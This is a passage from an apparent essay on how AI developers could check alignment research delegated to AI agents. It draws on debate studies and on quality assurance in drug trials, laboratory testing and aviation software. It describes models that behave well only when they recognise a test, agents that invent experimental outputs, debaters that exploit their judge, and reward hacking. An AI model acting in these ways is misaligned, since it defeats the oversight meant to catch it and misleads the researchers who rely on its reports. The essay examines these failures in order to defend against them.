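| Choosing the benchmark | Nothing | Whether it covers the kinds of dishonesty that matter |
| Writing the training code | The code works well enough to raise the score | Whether the training made the model worse at something else |
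| Choosing the training data | The data helped on these questions | Whether the model learned honesty or the style of the questions |
| Comparing methods | Which method scored highest | Whether the winner was lucky or exploited a flaw |
| Handling odd answers | Nothing | Whether an evasive answer counts as a lie |
| Writing the report | The headline figure | Which failures and doubts to mention |
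| Drawing a conclusion | Nothing | How the model will behave in real use |

Leike's remedies help with the middle of the table. Someone who reads the training data may notice that it closely resembles the benchmark. If agents try 100 methods and rerun the best five on new questions, most of the methods that scored well by luck will drop out. But Pfau's objection applies if copies of the same agent write the new questions. A few hundred questions that another team took from real conversations would probably help more than another 100 runs.

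This plan requires people to do the first and last steps, which is sensible and safer than delegating everything. However, people made these same mistakes with knowledge probes and sparse autoencoders, when they had far fewer results to interpret. With many more scores, they will be tempted to delegate the interpretation too.

### Training on easier tasks

Carlsmith expects the path to safe superintelligence to need conceptual research, so developers will eventually want agents to do work that people can't check well. One approach is to train an agent on easier tasks and hope the skill transfers. For example, Bowkis and colleagues describe an agent that will have to design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. Such a design is hard to grade, so developers train the agent on a task they can grade, predicting the results of existing honesty tests. To predict well, the agent may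 have to learn what makes models lie, and that knowledge should help it design the experiment.

It may also learn only how models behave in those particular tests. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this training can be no better than the tests it uses. They also reject the argument that agents' writing skill shows that training on mathematics and code transfers to fuzzy work. People can judge writing fairly easily, so developers can train models on it directly.

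Carlsmith suggests testing whether skill transfers from easier problems to harder ones. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that skill also transfers to level 3.

The weakness is that results from levels 1 and 2 can't show whether a model has learned to give correct answers or answers its graders will like. The graders at those levels know what is correct, so both kinds of model do equally well. At level 3 the graders make mistakes, and a model that has learned to give answers they like will give the wrong answers they prefer.

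Developers could make the difference visible by having non-experts grade the model during training and then having experts count how often it was right. Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for other people, mainly for testing oversight methods. Such tasks would show what a model does when its graders are wrong, but only on questions that some human can answer.

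### Debate and decomposition

The other approach is scalable oversight. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, the judge can be a person or a weaker AI:

1. Two copies of an AI defend opposite answers to the same question.
2. Each makes its case, reads the other's and attacks its weakest point.
3. After several rounds, the dispute should come down to something the judge can check.
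4. The judge picks a winner. If the developer is using debate for training, the winner gets the reward.

In the honesty example, one AI would claim that the training worked. The other might reply that all the questions share a format that never appears in real use. The judge could confirm this by looking at a handful of questions, without having to discover the problem alone. So debate is useful when an AI knows about a flaw that a person would recognise once someone pointed it out. If neither debater knows about the flaw, the debate won't reveal it.

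Decomposition splits the question up instead:

1. Someone breaks a hard question into smaller ones.
2. People or AIs answer those, splitting them again if they are still too hard.
3. Someone combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers can train an AI to give the combined answer directly and then use it to help with harder questions.

Splitting an evaluation into small pieces suits checks that can be done separately, such as whether the code did what the report claims and whether any test questions were in the training data. Carlsmith doubts that this approach can handle every evaluation. He imagines a huge team of average crowd workers trying to evaluate new research in string theory. They seem unlikely to succeed, even if someone splits up the task and lets them listen to AIs debating it. He adds that evaluating research produced by an AI as good as top human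 experts should be much easier than evaluating superhuman research.

Bowkis and colleagues identify two gaps in both methods. One is that some of the smaller questions still need judgement. A safety assessment might require someone to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model reveals about Agent N+1. Experts could disagree about this, and splitting the question further would not make it a matter of fact. Decomposition is still worthwhile if the smaller questions are easier than the original, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment.

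The other gap is in combining the answers. Debate treats a claim as a logical argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is true. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities, and their errors are often related. In the earlier example of ten studies that might share an assumption, treating the studies as independent gave a 0.1% chance of scheming instead of 17%. Existing methods have no satisfactory way to prevent this mistake.

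### What the debate experiments found

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Each person read two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, such as mirror life, and chose the one they thought was true. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. For comparison, other people heard from a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements. The researchers also used AI models as judges.

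| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41% | 58% | 0.028 |
| One person, single adviser | 51% | 49% | 1.0 |
| One person, debate on a related question | 51% | 58% | 1.0 |
| Several people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% | 0.068 |

It is encouraging that debate helped people while a single adviser didn't. But the judges in the main debate experiment were right less than half the time at the start, so tossing a coin would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. After the debate they were still wrong 42% of the time. Carro and colleagues also conclude that the benefit carries over to related questions, but their data don't support that (the p-value was 1.0). The result for groups is the most promising, although discussion can do harm.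 In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

AI judges had mixed results, which matters because people can't judge every debate themselves. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 study, AI judges imitating people with particular beliefs were right about COVID-19 claims 78.5% of the time with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. The AI judges may have had an advantage because models are trained on a great deal of text about COVID-19.

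An ordinary report from a research agent is more like advice from a single adviser than a debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which more capable advisers made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often. The advisers in this kind of experiment argue for the wrong answer half the time, which an honest research agent wouldn't do. The result is still a good reason to have a second agent argue against every important report.

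Debate may work less well as the gap in skill between AI and judge grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one, including debate and a search for backdoors in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but the rate fell in all four games as the stronger system improved.

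Carro and colleagues also review other recent work on debate. A 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues found that when debaters have no information that the judge lacks, debate helps only if they are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nobody has shown that models have this advantage on the hardest alignment questions. Wells and colleagues improved models' mathematical reasoning by training them with debate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues, however, reported the first evidence that training with debate leads to less reward hacking than standard training on AI feedback.

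### Questions with answers that the AI hasn't seen

The judges in these experiments chose between two short statements, which is very different from assessing a research programme. Both Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. propose a more realistic test that uses research finished after a model's training data ends, so that the experimenters know the results but the model doesn't. Carlsmith suggests giving such a model to physicists who don't know string theory and seeing whether they can use it to reproduce recent results in the field. Bowkis et al. also suggest giving agents the notes and code from a half-finished project and comparing how the agents and human researchers continue it.

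These are proposals, so they have no measured success rate yet. In the closest experiment, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions from two unpublished papers. That experiment tested the agents' research, not whether an oversight method could help a non-expert find its flaws.

Tests of this kind will probably make oversight look better than it is, because they use research projects that ended with an answer everyone accepts. People were able to check those answers, which they can't do for the worrying questions in alignment. To get closer to these questions, Carlsmith suggests that experimenters could write subtly bad philosophical arguments and see whether debate helps people find the flaws, or ask a model to forecast events that happened after its training data ends.

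Overturned results in alignment research would make a good test of the same sort. Experimenters could take a model whose training data ends before critics refuted the 2022 knowledge probe, give it and a human judge the original paper, and see whether debate or decomposition leads the judge to the flaw. This is closer to the real task than reproducing a settled result, because nobody could look up the answer before the refutation was published. However, only older, weaker models have training data that predates the older refutations, and there are few recent refutations to use with the best models.

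## What can quality assurance in regulated science teach?

People who keep the hardest judgements for themselves still need to know that the work they rely on is sound. Drug companies, medical laboratories and aircraft makers have the same problem. Their regulators have someone read the final report, but they also set rules for how people plan, record and check the work, often in response to a scandal or a disaster.

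### The laboratory that invented its data

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of rules for animal and test-tube studies of product safety. It owes much to the case of Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), then the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) reports that IBT ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35% to 40% of all such tests in the country's private laboratories.

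In 1969 the chemical company Monsanto hired Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) to run two-year studies of PCBs, industrial chemicals that had turned up in fish, birds and people. The finished reports looked scientifically rigorous, but loose rats had chewed the feet of caged ones, and some dead animals had decomposed too badly for anyone to examine their tissue. Staff had also replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. A laboratory assistant later testified that Paul Wright, the head of toxicology, made up body weights where they were missing.

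The client also influenced the results. IBT described one PCB product as "slightly tumorigenic" in a draft, a Monsanto manager asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and IBT made the change. Wright worked for Monsanto both before and after his time at IBT. In 1976 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found inconsistent data in one of IBT's studies, and in 1983 a court convicted Wright and two others of fraud. Rosner and Markowitz have both been expert witnesses in lawsuits against Monsanto, so their account of the company's role calls for some caution.

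The damage spread because so many decisions relied on one laboratory. Regulators told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 tests, and the fraud called into question 15% of the pesticides approved in the United States (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008, *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*). A developer that gives most of its safety research to one model takes a similar risk, even if the model is honest.

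### How Good Laboratory Practice works

FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978) became binding in 1979. Its main requirements work like this:

1. A named study director takes responsibility for the whole study, including how to interpret the results.
2. The director signs a written protocol before the study starts. Later changes need a formal amendment.
3. Staff record and archive the raw data, meaning everything someone would need to reconstruct the study.
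4. A quality assurance unit, made up of people who don't work on the study, inspects it while it is under way. At the end, the unit checks the report against the raw data and signs a statement of when it inspected and what it reported.
5. The unit also keeps a list of every study at the laboratory, which makes it harder to drop one quietly.
6. FDA inspectors can visit and copy records. If the laboratory refuses, FDA won't consider the study.

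One exception is that inspectors have no automatic right to see the quality assurance unit's notes on problems it found. This presumably makes the unit more willing to write problems down. An AI developer's internal reviewers might also be franker under such a rule, but outsiders would learn less.

These rules would have made IBT's fraud harder, because a substituted rat or an invented weight should leave a gap in the records. But no study seems to have compared similar laboratories with and without the rules, so it is hard to say how many errors they prevent. Many countries accept one another's GLP data without repeating the tests, according to WHO's *Handbook Good Laboratory Practice (GLP)* (2001). This is evidence that regulators trust the system, but it doesn't show how often the results are right.

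Record-keeping is the easiest part to transfer to AI agents. Software can log every command an agent runs and every result it gets, as long as the agent can't edit the log. For example, a log would expose the outputs that coding agents made up in the reproduction experiment, because no logged run would match them. Software can also easily produce a list of all studies.

The study director is harder to replace. An agent can sign a statement, but it has no career to lose and can't go to prison, so a person would have to take responsibility. That person could hardly follow 500 studies a month closely enough to vouch for them. The rule defines the quality assurance unit's independence by who works on the study, so one copy of a model could do the research and another could inspect it. This would satisfy the rule on paper, but both copies could still make the same mistakes.

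### The wrong rat

GLP doesn't cover whether a study is scientifically well designed. The WHO handbook says this and leaves regulators to judge a study's scientific value. A dispute over bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics that acts like the hormone oestrogen, showed what can happen when regulators treat GLP compliance as a sign of good science.

By 2008, FDA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had declared BPA safe at normal levels of exposure, relying mainly on a few industry-funded studies that followed GLP. They left out nearly 1,000 other studies that did not follow GLP, according to *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies to Assess Human Exposure*.

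Myers and colleagues found serious faults in the compliant studies. One used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen. These rats showed an effect only at doses of synthetic oestrogen more than 100 times what women take in contraceptive pills. In two others, the researchers gave some animals an oestrogenic drug as a positive control, a treatment already known to have an effect, but saw none. An experiment that can't detect a potent oestrogen provides little evidence about a weak one, but the researchers didn't acknowledge the failure in either report.

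Tyl defended the compliant studies, some of which she had directed, in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009). She argued that the critics had ignored the different roles of exploratory research and studies that follow official test guidelines. Regulators have reason to prefer methods that many laboratories have validated, since a new method may find effects that aren't real. Several of the critics had also produced research that they wanted regulators to use. They later wrote in *Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2009) that they did not object to the rules' original purpose of improving records and reducing fraud. In 2023 EFSA cut its safe daily intake of BPA by a factor of about 20,000, though Germany's risk assessment institute disagreed with the new figure.

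The positive control is probably the most useful device here for alignment research, because it tests the measure. Before using an honesty test on a new model, a developer can try it on a model deliberately trained to lie. Suppose honest models always pass the test, the developer initially thinks the new model is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and the new model passes. If the test catches 90% of dishonest models, the chance that this one is dishonest falls to 9%. If the test catches only 10%, the chance is still 47%. Without a positive control, the developer doesn't know how many dishonest models the test catches.

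But the control has to resemble the problem researchers are worried about. In the honesty-test example, the model lied in normal use but recognised the format of the questions. A control model that lies all the time would fail the test and make the test look sound, just as an enormous dose can produce an effect even in an insensitive rat. Only a control trained to behave well when it recognises a test would expose the flaw, and somebody would have to think of building one.

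### Choosing the outcome in advance

In 2004, New York State accused the drug company GlaxoSmithKline of concealing unfavourable trials of an antidepressant in children. Leading medical journals then announced that they would publish only trials whose sponsors had registered them publicly at the start. Registration fixes a trial's primary outcome, the result used to judge whether the treatment worked, so researchers can't choose one after seeing the data.

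Blinding also protects trials by keeping patients, and often doctors, from knowing who is getting the treatment. Many large trials have an independent data monitoring committee, which sees the results as they come in and can recommend stopping early. The people running the trial don't see those results, so they can't react to them. The current international guideline, ICH E6(R3), which regulators and industry adopted in January 2025, covers both blinding and monitoring committees.

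*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Positive results fell steeply, and the fall coincided with a new requirement to register trials.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
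| Compared the treatment with a placebo | 18 | 16 |
| Benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| Reduced deaths from all causes | 5 | At most 1 |

Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. Nearly half might have reported a success if their researchers had been free to choose the outcome.

We can't attribute the whole drop in reported benefits to registration, because none of the earlier trials was registered in advance and all of the later ones were. Anything else that changed around 2000, such as a shortage of good new drugs, could also have contributed. The last row of the table gives some support to this explanation, because reductions in deaths became rarer too, and researchers can't redefine death after seeing the data. However, the numbers are small, and the difference in that row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

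Psychology has similar evidence from registered reports. A journal reviews the plan for a registered report and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported a paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of this gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, but the gap is so large that selective reporting probably explains much of it.

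Registration is easy for AI agents to carry out and to evade. A drug company can't secretly run a five-year trial before registering it, but an agent can try many versions of an experiment and then register the one that worked. Registration is therefore much less useful without a complete log of what the agent ran beforehand. When the developer hopes for a negative result, such as no sign of deception, the registered plan must also include the smallest effect the test could detect.

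Blinding may be easier with agents than with people, because a developer can start again with a fresh copy if an agent learns too much. The developer could remove model names from transcripts so that the agent grading them doesn't know which model the company wants to release. But the writing style might still reveal which model produced a transcript.

### One trial or two?

For more than half a century, the FDA usually expected two successful trials before it approved a drug, to guard against one trial succeeding by chance (Eyewire, *FDA Officially Shifts to One Trial Standard for New Drug Approvals*). In February 2026, two of the agency's leaders announced that one trial plus supporting evidence would be the new default. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) points out that the law had allowed this since 1997. The supporting evidence can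 come from sources such as animal experiments, related drugs or an understanding of how the drug works.

Former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, 2026). FDA followed the policy with draft guidance on 22 June (King & Spalding, *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals*, 2026). Under the draft, FDA would consider how persuasive the single trial is, how strong the supporting evidence is, and whether a second trial would be ethical and practicable (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

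A second trial protects very well against chance. At the usual threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial in one trial and about a 0.06% chance in two. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that all trials of the drug share a flaw that makes it look beneficial. The drug would then have a 7.4% chance of looking beneficial in one trial and a 5.1% chance in two, so the second trial helps only modestly.

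Suppose the developer instead adds a different kind of evidence, which a useless drug would pass one time in five, whether or not the trial was flawed. The combined chance of being misled falls to 1.5%. In this example, weak evidence with different faults reduces the risk more than a second strong trial with the same fault. The advantage disappears if the developer can search many kinds of supporting evidence and submit whichever agrees with the trial. An AI agent could probably write a convincing explanation for almost any result.

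### Samples with known answers

In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that overworked laboratories were missing signs of cervical cancer in smear tests. The next year Congress passed a law that extended federal standards to nearly all US medical laboratories. Under the law, laboratories undergo proficiency testing, among other checks. An outside organisation sends a laboratory samples whose contents the organisation already knows, then checks the laboratory's answers. It typically sends five samples at a time, three times a year. The laboratory has to treat these samples like any patient's and may not send them elsewhere for a second opinion.

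Sending laboratories test samples with known contents measures their accuracy directly, which an inspection of records can't do. But laboratories can treat a sample differently when they know it is a test. Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985), in *Crisis in Drug Testing*, disguised test samples as ordinary urine specimens and had clinics send them to 13 laboratories. Individual laboratories reported between 11% and 94% of the samples containing barbiturates as negative. They concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests.

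AI agents that recognise tests create the same problem as laboratories that recognise test samples, and developers can also address it by hiding the tests among ordinary work. If a developer hides 50 tasks with known answers among 1,000 ordinary ones and the agent gets five of the 50 wrong, its error rate on tasks of this kind is probably between about 3% and 22%. Hidden samples cost much less for agents than for medical laboratories, and a developer can keep varying them.

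The weakness is in the phrase "tasks of this kind", because the test tasks may differ from the real ones. A chemist can add a known amount of a drug to urine, but nobody can prepare a research question about a superhuman model and know the right answer. In medicine, a processed sample can behave differently in the machine from a patient's fresh blood, so a laboratory can pass its tests and still give patients wrong results. A model trained to misbehave may similarly differ from one that came to misbehave by itself.

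### Software that does what it was told

Aircraft makers follow a standard called DO-178C, which sorts software by how much harm a failure could do. For the most critical software, engineers have to meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the author has to verify 30 of them. Engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. NASA goes further for important missions by having a separate organisation check the software. It has had this organisation since 1993, after outside reviewers recommended independent checks following the *Challenger* disaster.

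Very few airliners have crashed because their code departed from its specification, although nobody knows how much of this is due to the standard. The specification can also be wrong. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a program pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The program met its requirements, but false sensor readings activated it on two flights that crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

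People who work separately don't always make independent mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programs written separately at two universities from the same specification, and ran each on a million test cases. Several programs failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their faults were independent, because different people got the same hard problems wrong.

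A separate checker can therefore be independent in two ways. It can have no stake in the answer, like NASA's checkers, who have a separate budget and management, or it can be unlikely to make the same mistakes as the author. An AI developer could get the first kind of independence by paying an outside organisation that doesn't depend on the launch. The second is harder to get, because models from different companies already make similar errors. An outside team that used the same few models for its checking would have the right incentives but would still miss many of the errors the developer missed.

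### When paperwork replaces thought

All this takes time and money. A quality assurance unit that spent four hours on each of 500 studies a month would need about 12 full-time staff. WHO warns that laboratories in developing countries may struggle to find the staff and equipment for GLP, and a laboratory can't claim to comply if it follows only some of the rules.

A worse danger is that people stop thinking about whether a study makes sense once it has the right documents. The BPA dispute is an example, if the critics are right that regulators used compliance to filter out relevant research. ICH E6(R3) is meant to prevent this in clinical trials by having sponsors identify the few things most important to a trial's quality and concentrate on those.

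AI agents could make the problem worse because they are good at paperwork. A person who has to write a protocol, record each deviation and explain it may notice a mistake while doing so. An agent can produce the same documents in seconds after the experiment is over, and they may look better than a careful person's. The quality of the documents would then be almost no evidence of the quality of the research.

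FDA's rule also exempts basic exploratory studies, such as those that test whether a substance might be useful at all, which limits the work the rule requires. Agents could likewise explore with little more than an automatic log, while the stricter rules would apply to studies meant to support a safety decision. A promising exploratory result would then need a new study before anyone relied on it. That is a heavy burden for a two-year rat experiment, but many AI experiments take only hours to repeat.

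## What standards would delegated safety research have to meet?

It is better to check a result more thoroughly the more heavily people rely on it. A developer that held every result to the standard of a drug trial would lose most of the speed it gains from agents. Three grades are probably enough: exploratory work, which only suggests what to try next; guiding work, which other research builds on; and deployment work, which supports a decision to release a model or give it more power.

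| | Exploratory | Guiding | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims and tests fixed in advance | Not needed | Before the first run, the agent files its claim, its test and the results that would count against the claim | People also approve the plan, including the smallest effect the test must be able to detect |
| Records | A log of every run, which the agent can't edit | The report also lists everything the agent tried beforehand | Outside assessors can read the full log |
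| Replication | Not needed | Another company's model repeats the experiment from the written description | People also rebuild the key measurements |
| Search for disconfirming evidence | Not needed | A second agent gets a fixed budget to refute the claim | People outside the project also try, using a test that doesn't share the original's main assumption |
| Sign-off | Nobody | A named researcher who can explain the work without AI | Several senior people, each with a veto, and an outside assessor |

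Many of these requirements come from existing practice. Clinical researchers register in advance which outcomes they will measure, and the FDA's laboratory rules require complete records but exempt basic exploratory studies. The requirement for an explanation without AI comes from the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, software enforced similar rules by locking each agent's paper before any results came in and scoring only code that had passed review.

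OpenAI's September guidelines for training call for several senior leaders to review the safety argument for a training run, and any one of them could stop it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

The rest is a new, untested synthesis. It includes the three grades, the choice of checks for each, the budget for refuting a claim and the outside assessor's signature. Requiring replication by another company's model is also new, though there is evidence that models from different families make somewhat less similar errors.

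The grade of checking a result needs depends on how people use it, so it can change. If a safety case comes to rely on a dataset from an exploratory experiment, that dataset needs deployment-grade checks, and so does everything it depends on. Otherwise a developer could carefully check the last report in a chain and none of its inputs. IT之家 also reports that OpenAI wants to be able to trace every use of a misaligned model's output, such as data it generated or grades it assigned, so that staff can undo the effects. Developers need to be able to do the same with a research result that turns out to be wrong.

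These checks are for reassuring results. If an exploratory result suggests that a model is dangerous, the developer should respond without waiting for a replication. It can also use a promising training method before anyone has confirmed that the method works, as long as it doesn't count the method as evidence that the model is safe. An exception is a method that might hide the problem, as training a model against a lie detector could.

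### An agent reports that it has removed deception

Suppose a test for deception gives a small model 500 questions twice, first plainly and then with a reason to lie. The test treats the plain answer as the model's belief and counts a lie whenever the second answer contradicts it. An agent's training method cuts the rate of lying from 40% to 2%, and the agent reports that the method removes deception.

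If this result is treated as exploratory work, it requires only the code, the trained model and the log. If the log doesn't match the 2%, or the training data contain test questions, the result is rejected. The log might also show that this was the best of 60 methods, which wouldn't disqualify it but would be a good reason to expect a worse score next time. If it passes these checks, the method can go on a list of ideas worth testing, but nobody may cite it as evidence that a model is honest.

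Suppose other agents now want to build on the method, which makes it guiding work. The agent must first replace "removes deception" with a claim that a test could refute. For example, it could claim that the method cuts lying to below 5% in small models, on new kinds of question, without making their plain answers less accurate. It files this claim with its planned number of runs. Another team supplies 500 questions from real conversations, and another company's model rebuilds the method from the written description.

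If the rebuilt version lies on ten of the 500 questions, the true rate on such questions is probably between 1% and 4%, and the claim stands. If it lies on 20, the true rate could be as high as 6%, so the method needs a larger test first.

Meanwhile, the second agent looks for other reasons the score might have improved. A model that has learned to avoid answering would score well. So would one that gives the same false answer both times, because the test treats the plain answer as the model's belief. If accuracy on the plain questions has fallen from 90% to 60%, the method may have taught the model to lie consistently, and the claim fails. General checks of ability, such as those Chen and colleagues used, could miss a loss of accuracy limited to the subjects the model used to lie about.

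If the claim survives, a researcher has to explain the method and its weaknesses without AI before signing.

If the developer wants to cite the method as a reason to release Agent N+1, results from small models aren't enough. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so the developer has to test Agent N+1 after all its other training.

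The tests also need positive controls, including some that behave well when they recognise a test. Ten controls are too few, because even if the tests catch nine of them, the true detection rate for such models could still be as low as about 55%. Starting from even odds as before, a pass would then leave a 31% chance that Agent N+1 is deceptive, instead of the 9% implied by a 90% detection rate. If the tests catch 90 of 100 controls, the pessimistic estimate of that chance falls from 31% to about 15%.

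People then rebuild the scoring and read a sample of the transcripts. A team from outside the project looks for lies in records of staff using the model for real work, because those records don't depend on anyone's test questions. The claim fails if too many controls pass, lying returns after later training, the outside team finds a serious lie that nobody can explain, or anyone uses a veto. The developer could still release Agent N+1, but it would have to make the case for the model's safety without relying on this method.

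Even if all the checks go well, nobody could honestly sign a statement that the method removes deception. Suppose the outside team reads 10,000 conversations and would catch every lie, but finds none. The true rate could still be about 0.03%, which is 3,000 lies a day if people have ten million conversations a day with the model. The assessors could sign a statement that gives this limit, the conditions they tested and the share of controls they caught.

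These checks would probably have exposed the flaw in the earlier honesty test, whose questions all shared a tidy format that real conversations don't have. They would be less useful for catching a model that deceives people only when it has some power that nobody has given it yet.

### Testing the checkers

All of this depends on how good the reviewers are. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to catch them with help from AI. The aim is to learn which errors get through, how serious they are and which kinds of review work best. A developer could make this a routine test:

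1. Choose results that have held up when other people repeated them.
2. Plant errors in half of the reports, and keep a sealed list of what they are.
3. Mix all the reports into the reviewers' normal work without telling them.
4. Count how many errors of each type the reviewers find, and how many sound reports they wrongly reject.
5. Withdraw the altered reports before any other research can use them.

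The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Type of error | Planted | Found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the code | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| Test questions in the training data | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Unfavourable runs left out | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Conclusion that the measure doesn't support | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| All types | 160 | 88 | 55% |

The average of 55% is misleading. Suppose the same reviewers read a random sample of 60 real reports and find nothing wrong. By the earlier formula for clean samples, up to about 6% of all reports could still have serious bugs, and up to about a third could draw conclusions that their measures don't support. Someone told only that the reviewers found no errors can't know this, so every assurance should include the detection rate for each type of error. Bowkis and colleagues propose the exercise as research, and the reporting rule is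 part of the new synthesis.

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, because training on human approval may already have removed the most obvious natural errors. Planting an error may also leave small inconsistencies that a report with a natural error lacks. Detection rates for natural errors are therefore probably lower than those measured with planted errors.

A developer can also estimate how many natural errors its reviewers miss by having two teams read the same real reports separately. Suppose one team finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the errors the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the errors, which puts the total at around 30. The teams found 25 between them and missed about 5. But this estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same errors. For example, if neither can recognise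 a misinterpreted measure, the total of 30 doesn't include any errors of that type.

### Current commitments and laws

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, extends safety cases from deployment to training. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like this documentation to reach the level of a safety case, but for now calls that an "aspirational north star".

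Some of the details would also help with research. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, having people review training data as well as agents, and limiting how far a model may recognise tests. Those guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before its release.

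Anthropic has given outsiders the most access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access like an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. The team has six members and doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish, though Anthropic can request limited redactions (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). No other evaluator has this much access so far. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

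In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six METR assessors to spend most of their time just keeping up. Anthropic's main internal platform has about 30,000 agents, or about 5,000 for each assessor.

OpenAI named four outside assessors in November. One of them, Transluce, will assess something close to research quality by reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. The review starts in early December and lasts six weeks (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Transluce is not taking payment. It must report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A team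 of six from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).

Critics think this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, who could point out what the assessors are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

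Outside assessors can also rely on delegated research. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They reported that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. An assessor's report should therefore meet the same standard as the research it assesses, including a published detection rate.

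Signatories of the voluntary White House accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes its part as independent assessment of its safety controls. Under the accord or Illinois's audit law, an auditor who only confirms that a company followed its procedures won't have checked whether its research is right. ITPro also reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general says were 80 incidents involving a loss of control. Such a lawsuit can punish visible failures, but a mistaken research conclusion may not cause a visible failure until much later.

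As the companies and news reports describe them, none of these commitments sets a standard for AI-produced research or requires anyone to measure how many of its errors reviewers catch. Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests comes closest, because a flaw in those tests could lead to wrong conclusions in all the research that uses them.

### Cost, delay and competitors

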